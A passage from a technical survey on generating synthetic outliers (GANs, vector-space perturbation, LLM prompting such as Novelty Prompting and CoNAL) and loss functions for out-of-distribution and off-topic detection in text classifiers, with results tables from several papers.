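Mixing can only produce points between existing sentences. A generative model can learn where to put its examples, an idea that began with images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed the GAN method that Hendrycks and colleagues later compared with outlier exposure. Its generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image and minimises

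$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(y\mid G(z))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The term with $\beta$ measures how far the classifier's prediction $P_\theta$ is from uniform, so it is small when the classifier gives every class a similar probability. The other term is small when the discriminator $D$ classifies the image as real. Together, the terms should push the generator towards the sparse edge of the normal data, where images look realistic but fit no class. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and a threshold that accepted 95% of it, the detector caught 39.1% of pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, up from 14.0%.

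Lee and colleagues also showed the generator surrounding two clusters of points in a plane. But they had given it a classifier already trained on outliers, as Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. When Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without first training the classifier on outliers, the generator covered only part of the edge, even after much tuning. They expect the problem to be worse in higher dimensions.

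Text adds another difficulty. The generator learns from gradients that pass back to it through the example, and the choice of a particular word blocks them. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, got around this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a request into a vector, called its latent code, and turn the code back into words. Their system works as follows:

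1. The autoencoder trains on normal requests, with noise added to the codes so that small changes to a code still give sensible text.
2. A generator turns random noise into fake codes, and trains to make them indistinguishable from real ones to a discriminator.
3. The decoder turns each fake code into a request. An auxiliary classifier predicts its intent, and the generator also trains to make that prediction as uncertain as possible.
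4. The intent classifier that will do the actual work trains to be uncertain about the generated requests, much as in outlier exposure.

To let gradients through in step 3, the auxiliary classifier receives "soft" words. If the decoder gives "fare" a probability of 70% and "rent" 30%, the classifier receives 0.7 times the vector for "fare" plus 0.3 times the vector for "rent". During training, the system sharpens the probabilities until each soft word is close to a single real word. Replacing soft words with a trial-and-error estimate of the gradient lowered AUROC on CLINC150 from 95.4% to 93.9%.

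Zheng and colleagues also used Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's assistant, and held out 310 of its 1,310 intents as OOD. Another test set contained chit-chat and nonsense from Bixby's logs. The table gives AUROC for a small convolutional classifier, with maximum softmax probability as the detection score. The middle column shows results with cruder outliers, made by randomly replacing about half the words in normal requests.

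| OOD test data | No outliers | Random replacements | Generated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, out-of-scope queries | 92.9% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Bixby, held-out intents | 72.7% | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| Bixby, chit-chat and nonsense | 88.4% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

These results fit the theory poorly. Zheng and colleagues designed the generator to imitate normal requests because unfamiliar inputs that resemble normal ones are the hardest to catch, yet the gain was about one point on the held-out intents and ten on chit-chat. This may be because generated requests such as "Please obtain French" and "Can you help me an setting" read more like damaged versions of known requests than like new ones. On CLINC150, the ODIN score reached 95.1% without any outliers, so the advantage there was also small.

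Also training the autoencoder and discriminator on unlabelled requests from user logs helped more on the held-out intents, raising AUROC to 75.9%. Using the same logs directly as outliers lowered it to 33.7%, presumably because they contained many normal requests and the classifier learned to assign them low confidence.

In *OodGAN*, Marek and Auvray (2021) dropped the autoencoder and trained a GAN to generate text directly. They report relative reductions in FPR95 of 28% on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and 67% on ROSTD, compared with Zheng's system.

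### Pushing words away from their neighbours

Mixing requires at least two classes, so it can't be used in the one-class setting. *SIM*, from September 2026, works there by moving one vector at a time. It also scores every word in a text, not just the text as a whole. BERT's vectors mostly reflect meaning. "I is" and "I am" mean the same, so the wrong verb gets a vector close to the right one, and a detector based on distance misses it. *SIM* is therefore designed to create pseudo-anomalies that stay close to normal words.

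For a word vector $z_i$, the generator finds the $K$ nearest other words in the batch and adds up the vectors that point from them to $z_i$. The sum $r_i$ points away from the neighbours. The generator then moves the word in that direction:

$$z_i' = z_i + \beta\, \frac{r_i}{\lVert r_i\rVert}\, \bar d_i$$

Here $\bar d_i$ is the average distance to the $K$ neighbours, so words in crowded regions move less, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. The generator then rescales the result to be as far from the centre of the batch as the original word was. Suppose the centre is (0, 0), the word is at (3, 0), and its two neighbours are at (3, −1) and (3, −3). The push is straight up and the average distance is 2. With $\beta = 2$, the word moves to (3, 4), which is 5 from the centre, and rescaling to the original distance of 3 brings it to (1.8, 2.4).

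After the rescaling, distance from the centre no longer distinguishes pseudo-anomalies from normal words, which removes the kind of clue that EliDecide's short mixtures may contain. However, if a word's neighbours all lie between it and the centre, the push is straight outwards and the rescaling cancels it exactly, leaving a normal word labelled "anomaly".

The detector splits each word vector into parts, compares the parts using attention, and outputs a score. Training pulls the scores of normal words towards a fixed centre and pushes the scores of pseudo-anomalies at least a set number of standard deviations above it. The experiments use three kinds of anomaly. TokenCore, an earlier method, scores a word by its distance from the nearest normal word. GPT-4.1-nano is a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. The figures are AUROC for single words.

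| Anomaly | TokenCore | GPT-4.1-nano | SIM with random noise | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish in text messages | 70.3% | 92.2% | 49.4% | 98.4% |
| Negative words in reviews | 81.9% | 47.5% | 43.2% | 74.8% |
| Grammatical errors | 64.0% | 42.4% | 48.7% | 72.1% |

When Gaussian noise replaced the push away from neighbours (the "random noise" column), detection fell to chance or below, so the way the vectors move clearly matters. But the examples alone don't explain the 98.4% on gibberish, because SIM also fell to chance there when a plain network replaced its attention layer. On reviews, TokenCore and LUNAR, both distance-based methods, had a higher AUROC than SIM. BERT's vectors already separate negative words from the rest, so hard pseudo-anomalies help less. SIM did have a larger area under the precision–recall curve on reviews (0.178 against 0.048 for TokenCore). On grammatical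 errors, SIM's area was only 0.052, so a user would have to look through many false alarms.

The best strength $\beta$ depended on the type of anomaly. A larger $\beta$ worked best for grammar and review anomalies, because a small one barely changed the word, while a smaller $\beta$ worked best for gibberish. In the one-class setting, a developer has no anomalies to tune $\beta$ on and would have to guess which type will appear.

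### Examples that nobody can read

Choi and colleagues could check OutFlip's sentences by reading them, but mixed or displaced vectors come with no text to read. Researchers can plot the vectors in two dimensions to see whether they overlap with normal ones. The plot doesn't show what a customer would have to type to produce such a vector, or whether any message would produce it. Zheng's generated requests are an exception because the decoder turns them into words, and reading them exposes their broken grammar.

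Pseudo-anomalies made by moving points in vector space can have real meaning, although *SIM* argues for doing without text on the grounds that they cannot. A small push away from one word can end near the vector of another ordinary word, and training would then count that word as an anomaly without anyone noticing.

Vectors are also harder to reuse with another classifier than OutFlip's sentences are. A mixed vector works only with the encoder that produced the vectors it was mixed from, and if that encoder is still training, as in Zhan's method, the mixed vector is out of date after the next update.

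## Asking language models to write the unfamiliar examples

A language model can write an unfamiliar example as a complete, grammatical sentence that people can read and check. Controlling what the model writes is difficult because the text must resemble the normal data without being an ordinary example of a known class.

### Steering GPT-2 towards the edge of the normal data

*PnPOOD* (Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig, 2021) gave GPT-2 the first two words of a normal text and steered its output towards a list of words about another subject. The steering technique, Plug and Play Language Models, does not retrain GPT-2. In the paper's example, a post about software for Unix computers began with "This article", and the list contained science words such as "astronomy", "cell" and "climate". GPT-2 continued "This article" with a sentence about a study of the global climate.

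Some of the output was still very far from the normal data, so Rawat and colleagues filtered it by distance. They computed BERT vectors for the normal texts, found their centre $C$, and measured the distance $d$ from the centre that covers 95% of them. A generated sentence $x$ with vector $f(x)$ stays in the training set only if

$$d < \lVert f(x) - C \rVert < d + 10$$

The remaining sentences lie just outside the normal data, and the classifier learns to give them uniform probabilities, as in outlier exposure. The width of 10 gave the best detection of the six values tried, so choosing it seems to have required OOD data.

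The main test used posts from 20 Newsgroups, grouped into broad domains. A small recurrent classifier learned the topics within one domain (computers, sports or politics), and posts from the other two served as OOD data. Averaged over the six combinations, AUROC was 64% without outliers, 87% with real posts about science and religion as outliers, and 90% with PnPOOD's sentences. The small lead over real posts may come from the distance filter, which only the generated sentences went through.

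Training on outliers made one of the paper's failures worse. A post about changing the springs on a truck contained email addresses at apple.com. The classifier for computer posts gave it a top probability of 65% when trained without outliers, 84% when trained with real posts as outliers, and 98% when trained with outliers generated by PnPOOD. The generated sentences evidently did not teach the classifier that a computer company's name can appear in a post about trucks.

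### Novelty Prompting

PnPOOD needs someone to choose the other subject and supply its vocabulary. Xu and colleagues, who had found that Wikipedia text helps little with new classes, let a language model propose the subjects too. Their method, Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning (CoNAL), gets its outliers from a procedure called Novelty Prompting. Suppose a classifier of AGNews stories knows the classes business, sports and world, and the researchers have held out science and technology. The procedure then works like this:

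1. GPT-3 receives the instruction "Generate a diverse list of news genres" and the three known classes as the start of the list. It continues the list with labels such as "entertainment" and "lifestyle". The researchers combine the results of five runs, because a single run tends to stay within one narrow group of subjects.
2. A thesaurus removes synonyms of the known classes. In a classifier of emotions that knows "joy", for instance, it removes "happiness". The researchers also delete the name of the held-out class, in case GPT-3 has seen the dataset.
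3. GPT-J, a smaller open model with 6 billion parameters, receives one labelled story from each known class. In the paper's example, these are about a hotel company's new chief executive, candidates for the football Hall of Fame, and Afghan warlords. The prompt ends with a new label, such as "entertainment", and no story.
4. GPT-J writes a story to go with the label. One of its entertainment stories described the film *Jersey Girl*.

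Steps 3 and 4 repeat with random labels and different normal stories until there are 100,000 examples. The normal stories keep the output looking like news, and the label is meant to give it a new subject.

The label does not always lead GPT-J to write an unfamiliar example. For "technology", which presumably escaped deletion because the dataset calls the class "Sci/Tech", GPT-J wrote about Yahoo Japan buying a majority stake in another company, a business story that belongs to a known class. For "lifestyle", it wrote about new iPhones going on sale in Britain, which does fit the held-out class, although the prompt never named that class.

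### Where CoNAL's improvement comes from

Xu and colleagues compared several sources of outliers, using the same datasets and held-out classes as their test of Wikipedia text. The loss penalised a classifier only when it was more confident about an outlier than about a normal example, so the figures for WikiText and real examples differ from the earlier ones for outlier exposure.

| Source of outliers | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED | Average AUROC |
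|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 76.6% | 76.4% | 85.0% | 46.3% | 71.1% |
| WikiText | 81.0% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 45.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-J, instruction only | 84.8% | 78.8% | 90.7% | 44.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-J, instruction and normal examples (few-shot) | 88.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% | 49.7% | 77.9% |
| Novelty Prompting | 90.8% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 50.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-J, given the held-out class's name | 92.0% | 84.9% | 94.2% | 51.2% | 80.6% |
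| Real examples of the held-out class | 98.3% | 91.7% | 98.8% | 63.1% | 88.0% |

(The WikiText average is the paper's own figure, although the four results average 73.7%.)

Much of the gain came from showing GPT-J normal examples, without any new labels. Proposing labels added 1.5 points, giving GPT-J the true name of the held-out class added only another 1.2, and using real examples of that class added another 7.4. Writing good examples was therefore a bigger problem than guessing the right class.

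The researchers' inspection of the news examples supports the same conclusion. About 82% of the labels GPT-3 proposed for AGNews were new, but only 41% of the stories GPT-J wrote for them came from new classes. Around half belonged to a known class, and the rest were not plausible news. Without labels, 26% of the stories were novel. GPT-J was good at copying the form of a news story but much worse at following the label. A stronger model would probably follow it more closely, though the researchers tested nothing larger than GPT-J for this step.

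On TREC-10, only 40% of the generated labels were new. The dataset's classes include "entity", which is so broad that most other labels fall inside it, and a thesaurus can't detect that. TREC-10 still had the largest improvement of the four datasets, so noisy examples can be useful.

CoNAL failed on TACRED, where its AUROC of 50.9% was barely better than guessing. The classifier was trained on six relations between two entities and had to flag 35 others. Xu and colleagues suspect that it relied on the types of the entities. If every training sentence linking a person to a city says where the person lives, the classifier may be just as confident about a sentence that says where the person died. GPT-J also often failed to produce the required format, with one marked subject and one marked object, and the researchers had to discard roughly 90% of its output. But even real examples reached only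 63.1% with this loss, so better generated examples alone would not have solved the task.

The researchers did not know everything in GPT-J's training data, so they could not rule out that it did well by copying stories from the dataset. To check, they counted the word sequences its stories shared with the test set. On AGNews, 4.1% of the five-word sequences in the generated stories also occurred in the test set, compared with 13.1% for real stories from the held-out classes, so large-scale copying is unlikely.

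In 2022, generating 100,000 examples took several hours on one graphics card. Training with only 1,000 examples beat ordinary training on all four datasets, as judged by a measure that combines detection with classification accuracy.

### Generating outliers for a known test

Abbas and colleagues used a much larger generator, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and prompted it differently for near- and far-OOD data. For near-OOD data, they gave it normal texts and asked for texts of another kind in a similar style. Normal texts are poor examples for generating far-OOD data such as mathematics problems, so they generated that data in two stages. Llama first wrote a few problems from a description alone, then wrote more using those as examples. A filter removed output that was repetitive, badly formed, too long, or too short.

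The detector was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned to assign one of three labels. For online comments, the labels were non-toxic, toxic and OOD. The other normal dataset came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions to chatbots and their answers, sorted by type of harm. The category used as normal data was non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, and the detector judged whether the answers were acceptable.

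The table gives FPR95, which here means the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal. The third column shows the best of four scores, including maximum softmax probability, from a classifier trained only on normal data.

| Normal data | OOD data | No outliers (best score) | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
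| Online comments | Python problems (MBPP) | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Online comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.89% | 10.16% | 0.06% |
| Online comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 83.83% | 12.66% | 4.79% |
| BeaverTails | School mathematics | 24.49% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| BeaverTails | Python problems | 34.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails: sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.71% | 55.78% | 22.00% |
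| BeaverTails | BeaverTails: discrimination and hate speech | 91.67% | 66.38% | 50.56% |

Generated outliers worked perfectly for mathematics and code and fairly well for film reviews, but more than half of the OOD inputs went undetected when the normal and OOD texts both came from BeaverTails. Accuracy on normal inputs also fell for the first BeaverTails pair. The three-label model classified 68.9% of them correctly with generated outliers and 73.5% with real outliers, compared with 83.5% for the model without an OOD label.

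The prompts, printed in the paper's appendix, greatly limit what these results can prove, because each one describes the kind of text that the detector later had to catch. For the test on school mathematics, Abbas and colleagues asked for mathematics problems with the "####" that precedes the final answer in GSM8K. They asked for film reviews for SST-2 and implicitly toxic statements about listed minority groups for ToxiGen. The BeaverTails prompts name the harm categories in the test set.

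A developer could write such prompts only after working out which unfamiliar inputs to expect, so the results measure how well generated text can replace real text of a known kind. Such a replacement is useful when the real text is scarce or private, but preparing for unknown inputs is a harder problem. Novelty Prompting addresses that problem, and Xu and colleagues treated giving GPT-J the name of the held-out class as an unrealistic advantage.

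The comparison with the four scores is also uneven because the classifier behind them was trained without outliers. A detector trained on Novelty Prompting's examples would have been a fairer comparison, since it would have had no information about the test.

Abbas and colleagues ran one test on a kind of text absent from training. A detector trained on generated ToxiGen-like statements and mathematics problems accepted none of the Python problems. This is encouraging, but code is one of the easier things to detect because it looks so unlike online comments.

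FPR95 depended more on the choice of test than on changes to the system. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion-parameter one raised FPR95 from 10.16% to 13.62% on film reviews and from 12.66% to 18.82% on ToxiGen, and left it at zero on mathematics. The researchers also tried a separate two-label detector alongside the original classifier. Its FPR95 was 8.13% on film reviews and 14.47% on ToxiGen, and it left the classifier's accuracy on normal comments at 92.0%.

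Many of the detector's errors on ToxiGen would do little harm in moderation. It failed to flag 145 statements as OOD, but it correctly labeled the toxicity of 111 of them.

### Two practical uses

The ninth pair of datasets tested a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give better ones. The model, Starling, chose the better of two answers 98% of the time in ordinary chat but only 58% in reasoning tasks. Abbas and colleagues added one layer to flag reasoning tasks, so that a developer could ignore the scores on them. The layer was right 94.8% of the time when trained on generated examples and 95.2% when trained on real ones. The reasoning tasks were mathematics and code, so this was again a far-OOD test.

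The other use was selective classification, in which a system declines to answer the inputs it is most likely to get wrong. With online comments as normal data and ToxiGen as OOD, using the detector to decline a fifth of all inputs removed 60% of the OOD ones. Using the DICE score, one of the four scores that use no outliers, removed 34%. With the detector, the system also made fewer errors on the inputs it still answered.

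On both BeaverTails pairs, however, maximum softmax probability led to slightly fewer errors overall than the trained detector. In the first pair, it removed only 27% of the OOD inputs, compared with 44% for the detector, but it also removed many normal inputs on which the classifier had low confidence. Removing those inputs helps in selective classification because a classifier often gets them wrong, although the paper calls it a mistake. A detector trained only to find unfamiliar text is not trained to remove them.

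### Detecting the writer instead of the subject

When people write the normal data and a language model writes the outliers, a classifier can separate the two by style. This shortcut is like recognising rare nouns or mask tokens, and a test on generated text would not expose it. ToxiGen is therefore a weak check, because a language model wrote it too.

One precaution is to have the language model write both the normal and the unfamiliar examples. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) did this in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* to detect off-topic requests to chatbots. They had GPT-4o invent instructions for specialised chatbots, such as one that answers questions about healthcare policy, and then write suitable and unsuitable requests for each. Random seed words and varied request lengths made the output more diverse. The detector takes the instructions and the request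 as input and predicts whether they match, so a developer can use it for a new chatbot without retraining it.

A fine-tuned RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 99% on requests that GPT-4o had written for testing. It scored 80% on JailbreakBench, an outside collection of harmful and harmless requests, where a second detector with a different design scored 92%. The drop is hard to interpret because Chua and colleagues paired each outside request with the instructions of a random chatbot. Most of the harmless requests were therefore probably off-topic too, yet flagging them seems to have counted as an error. The researchers acknowledge that generated requests may carry traces of the generator's style and that real use could differ considerably.

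Another precaution is to make the generated text harder to tell from real text. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, borrowed the idea from generative adversarial networks but used language models and written feedback in place of gradients. Their system starts with real, harmless user requests and a description of what is off-topic, and repeats four steps:

1. A generator writes off-topic requests.
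2. A discriminator receives one real and one generated request, decides which is which, and explains its choice.
3. The system summarises the clues that gave generated requests away and the features that made them pass as real.
4. An optimiser rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the clues and keep the convincing features.

The discriminator's own prompt has to stay fixed. When the researchers tried to improve that prompt too, the discriminator gradually switched from separating real and generated requests to separating harmless and harmful ones. The two tasks have the same answers here because every real request in the training data is harmless and every generated one is harmful.

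Lakara and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase tested the method on a chatbot that answers questions about cash management. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model on 250 real requests and 250 generated ones. The test contained only real requests, 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic. Macro F1 was 0.66 with the full procedure and 0.45 when the generator wrote its requests in one pass, without feedback.

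A detector that called every request on-topic would score 0.44 on this test. The one-pass detector was therefore nearly useless, and its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught about two of the 46 off-topic requests. By the same calculation, the full procedure caught about 22 and raised about 24 false alarms. That is still too unreliable for many purposes, but the comparison is valuable because people wrote all the test requests. A detector that had learned to recognise generated text would probably perform as the one-pass detector did, although other faults in the examples could have had the same effect.

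Feedback mattered less for prompt injections, which are attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. On real requests to a different system, macro F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.92. Prompt injections often have distinctive wording, which may make them easier to imitate in one pass.

A language model can also rewrite a real text instead of writing one from scratch. *LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) describes a procedure that picks an unsuitable label for a text and has a language model rewrite the text to match it, while keeping the dataset's style and roughly its usual length. The procedure resembles an entity swap applied to a whole passage, though it is meant to make anomalies for a benchmark.

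### Generated papers in citation networks

That benchmark uses text-rich graphs, which are networks where each node has a text. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers with titles and abstracts, and the links are citations. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on such graphs to flag papers from unknown fields. Their system, GOE-LLM, makes its outliers in one of two ways.

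In the first method, GPT-4o-mini writes titles and abstracts for ten papers in each unknown field, and the system turns them into vectors and adds them to the graph as new nodes. In the second, GPT-4o-mini reads 200 unlabelled papers already in the graph, and the system treats those that match no known field as outliers. Training then pushes the OOD scores of papers from known fields below one margin and those of the outliers above another. The table gives AUROC.

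| Graph | No outliers (best method) | Generated papers | Selected papers | Real, labelled outliers (best method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.1% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Citeseer | 77.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| Pubmed | 66.3% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| Wiki-CS | 89.2% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Generated papers helped a little on three graphs and much more on Pubmed, a graph of 19,717 papers. AUROC on Pubmed rose from 59.5% with no generated papers to 74.0% with three, 79.1% with ten and 80.4% with twenty. A few well-chosen examples can apparently be enough when only one field is unknown.

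But the generator received the names of the unknown fields, as with Abbas's prompts. Xu, Yao and colleagues also used real OOD papers to choose the weight of the outlier loss and decide when to stop training. The selection method doesn't need the names, but it requires a collection that already contains unfamiliar papers. It did at least as well on every graph, even though GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether a paper was OOD only 72% to 84% of the time.

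A later comparison, *Both Topology and Text Matter* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It tested GOE-LLM's selection method and LLMGuard, which invents new fields from the names of the known ones and writes papers for them, much like Novelty Prompting. On all six graphs, both had a lower AUROC than GRASP, which uses the links between papers and no outliers. On Cora, GRASP scored 94.0%, LLMGuard 89.7% and GOE-LLM 89.4%. The experimental set-up affects these scores, since GRASP scored 88.1% on Pubmed here and 66.3% in the GOE-LLM experiments.

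Zhu and colleagues see a trade-off between inventing outlier papers and selecting real ones. Invented papers rarely belong to a known field but may not resemble the unfamiliar papers that actually arrive, while some selected papers do belong to known fields. To reduce such errors, their selection method, LG-Plug, groups similar unlabelled papers and has a language model assign fields to a few near the centre of each group. It uses papers from a group as outliers only if the most common answers include no known field. Adding these outliers to GRASP raised its AUROC from 94.0% to 95.9% on Cora and from 88.1% to 94.6% on Pubmed.

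## Labels and loss functions for imperfect examples

About half of the news stories that GPT-J generated for CoNAL belonged to classes the classifier was already trained to recognize. Replacing words causes the same problem. For *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, crowd workers read 1,000 requests made with the phrase-replacement method of Shu and colleagues and found that up to 39% still expressed a known intent. One replacement changed "how do you say please in arabic" to "how do you say please in Spanish?", which is still a request for a translation. Image generators make such errors too, and *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023) calls them "mistaken OOD generation". How much these errors harm the classifier depends on which outputs the loss function rewards.

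### What a wrong example does

Suppose a classifier knows four classes, and training includes an ordinary translation request as an outlier by mistake. The classifier outputs (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with translation first. Under the uniform target of outlier exposure, the penalty is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\log 0.7 + 3\log 0.1\right) \approx 1.82$$

The minimum loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so training pushes the classifier away from a correct answer. The gradient on the translation logit is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. If the same request also appears in the normal data with its proper label, that copy gives a gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. When both copies count equally, the mislabeled copy pushes the logit down more than the correctly labeled one pushes it up. The two gradients cancel when translation gets a probability of 0.625.

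*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the ideal output for several training rules, including two common alternatives to the uniform target. One adds an "unknown" class to the classifier. The other trains a separate binary detector to distinguish normal inputs from outliers, and trains the classifier on normal data only. The table applies the paper's formulas to the translation request, assuming its class is otherwise certain.

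| Training rule | Half of such requests wrongly used as outliers | Nine in ten wrongly used |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | translation 62.5%, other classes 12.5% each | translation 32.5%, others 22.5% each |
| Extra "unknown" class | translation 50%, unknown 50% | translation 10%, unknown 90% |
| Separate detector | translation 100%; detector gives "normal" 50% | translation 100%; detector gives "normal" 10% |

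With the uniform target, translation always stays ahead, but its lead can become too small for a real network to learn. An extra class fails more abruptly. Once the mistakes outnumber the correct examples, "unknown" wins and the assistant turns away a request it could have handled. A separate detector will turn it away too, though the classifier underneath still knows the answer. (If the two share an encoder, the mistakes can still affect the classifier through it.)

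In image experiments with borrowed pictures as outliers, the choice between these rules made little difference on average. At thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, detectors trained with the uniform target wrongly accepted 19.5% of OOD images, those with an extra class accepted 19.3%, and binary detectors that shared the classifier's network accepted 18.9%. Detectors trained without outliers accepted 60.8%.

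The methods differ on new classes in a way the averages do not show. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on pictures from the classes of CIFAR-100. The binary detector accepted 77.5% of these unfamiliar pictures and the classifier with an extra class accepted 72.0%, both worse than the 60.4% for ordinary training. The classifier trained with a uniform target accepted 54.1%. The scores from the binary detector and the extra class measure only how much an input resembles the training outliers, while the uniform-target score also reflects how well the input fits a known class. Multiplying the binary detector's output by the classifier's top probability lowered its acceptance rate to 58.8%.

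### Removing or discounting the mistakes

A developer can also try to remove the bad examples before training. *GOLD* (Chen and Yu, 2021) trained a binary detector for dialogues, starting from a small set of real out-of-scope examples and making more by swapping in sentences from other collections. It kept a new dialogue only if a majority of three existing detectors classified it as out of scope. Without this filter, results were worse on all three of the paper's datasets. The effect was largest on STAR, where some of the borrowed questions overlapped with subjects the assistant could handle.

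Voting will tend to discard unfamiliar dialogues that the three detectors misclassify as normal, and those are the examples a new detector most needs.

Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, kept every example but gave the harmful ones less weight. Their generator, GOT, replaces words that are closely tied to an intent. For each new request, they estimated how much the classifier's loss on normal validation data would fall if training left that request out. Calling this estimate $\phi$, they set the weight to

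$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\gamma\phi/(\phi_{\max}-\phi_{\min})\right)}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weights differ. A request with no estimated effect gets 0.5. When GOT turned "what benefits are provided by my insurance" into a question about "services", which means nearly the same, the weight was only 0.19. But "what's on the agenda list", made from a question about a reminder list, got 0.78, the highest weight of the eight examples in the paper, although its meaning hardly changed either. The validation loss measures how well the classifier sorts normal requests, so a low value of $\phi$ doesn't mean that a request is unfamiliar.

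Weighting raised AUROC from 97.9% to 98.9% on SNIPS and from 97.2% to 97.3% on CLINC150. It requires training the classifier twice because the first version produces the estimates used for weighting.

### The contrastive confidence loss

Xu and colleagues left the mistakes in and changed the loss. If $c(x)$ is the classifier's highest probability for an input $x$, CoNAL minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}},\,x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[\max\{0,\; c(x')-c(x)\}\right]$$

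The second term, the contrastive confidence loss, penalises an outlier $x'$ only when the classifier is more confident about it than about a normal example $x$. Each batch has 40 normal examples and 40 outliers, and the loss averages over all 1,600 pairs.

The mistaken translation request has a top probability of 0.7, so its loss is zero when it is compared with normal examples at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If the batch also has a normal example at 0.6, that pair has a loss of 0.1. The classifier can therefore still recognise the request, as long as it is more confident about most other normal requests.

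This is a ranking loss like GAT-MA's, but it has no margin and compares each outlier with arbitrary normal examples. An example wrongly labeled as an outlier therefore doesn't have to score a full point below the sentence it came from.

The contrastive loss would be tolerant even if every supposed outlier were really a normal example. The average penalty would be half the average difference in confidence between two normal examples. Training would even out the classifier's confidence, but a classifier that was equally sure of every example would incur no penalty. Under the uniform target, the same outliers would pull every class probability towards $1/K$.

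### What happened with generated outliers

Xu and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on the examples from Novelty Prompting, using each loss. Accuracy here is the share of test examples from known classes that the classifier labels correctly.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no outliers | Accuracy, uniform target | Accuracy, contrastive loss | AUROC, uniform target | AUROC, contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
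| TREC-10 | 96.6% | 71.3% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 90.8% |
| AGNews | 96.1% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 85.5% | 82.6% |
| Emotion | 97.7% | 96.4% | 97.8% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| TACRED | 95.0% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 53.5% | 50.9% |

On TREC-10, the uniform target lowered accuracy by 25 points and made detection slightly worse than ordinary training did (74.2% against 76.6%). The contrastive loss kept accuracy within 0.2 points of ordinary training on every dataset. On AGNews and TACRED, however, the uniform target had a higher AUROC than the contrastive loss, despite the flawed examples.

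TREC-10 is by far the smallest of the four datasets, with about 2,800 training questions against 100,000 generated ones. To find out why it suffered so much, the researchers varied three things:

- **Noise.** They replaced the generated examples with real questions from the held-out class, then mixed in growing numbers of questions from the known classes. Accuracy fell steadily under the uniform target and stayed stable under the contrastive loss. People wrote all of these questions, so GPT-J's style can't be the cause.
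- **Number of outliers.** With more than 100 generated examples, the uniform target began to harm both accuracy and detection on TREC-10, and both dropped quickly once the outliers outnumbered the training questions. With the contrastive loss, detection kept improving up to 100,000.
- **Training-set size.** They cut the AGNews training set down while keeping 100,000 outliers. The uniform target lost up to 35 points of accuracy with 30 training examples and more than 25 with 300. The contrastive loss lost fewer than 10 even at the smallest sizes, and nothing noticeable from 1,000 examples upwards.

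In the last test, training with the uniform target gave worse detection than ordinary training when there were fewer than 3,000 AGNews examples, but better detection than the contrastive loss when there were about 10,000 or more. Accuracy still fell a little.

These results fit the formula of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Under the uniform target, an ideal classifier would still rank the correct class first however many of the outliers were mistakes, so accuracy would not have to fall. But the correct class's lead could be very small, and TREC-10's classifiers had few normal questions from which to learn it. With plenty of normal data, the network can learn this lead and still benefit from the stronger push on the correct outliers.

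### Clean outliers favour the uniform target

The ranking of the two losses reversed when the researchers used real examples of the held-out classes. Average AUROC was 96.7% with the uniform target and 88.0% with the contrastive loss. Most of that gap comes from TACRED, where the scores were 89.0% and 63.1%. On TREC-10 and Emotion, the two scores were within a point of each other.

The model trained with the uniform target on these clean outliers reached 96.4% accuracy on TREC-10, almost the same as without any outliers. The 25-point loss on that dataset therefore came from applying the target to bad examples rather than from the target itself.

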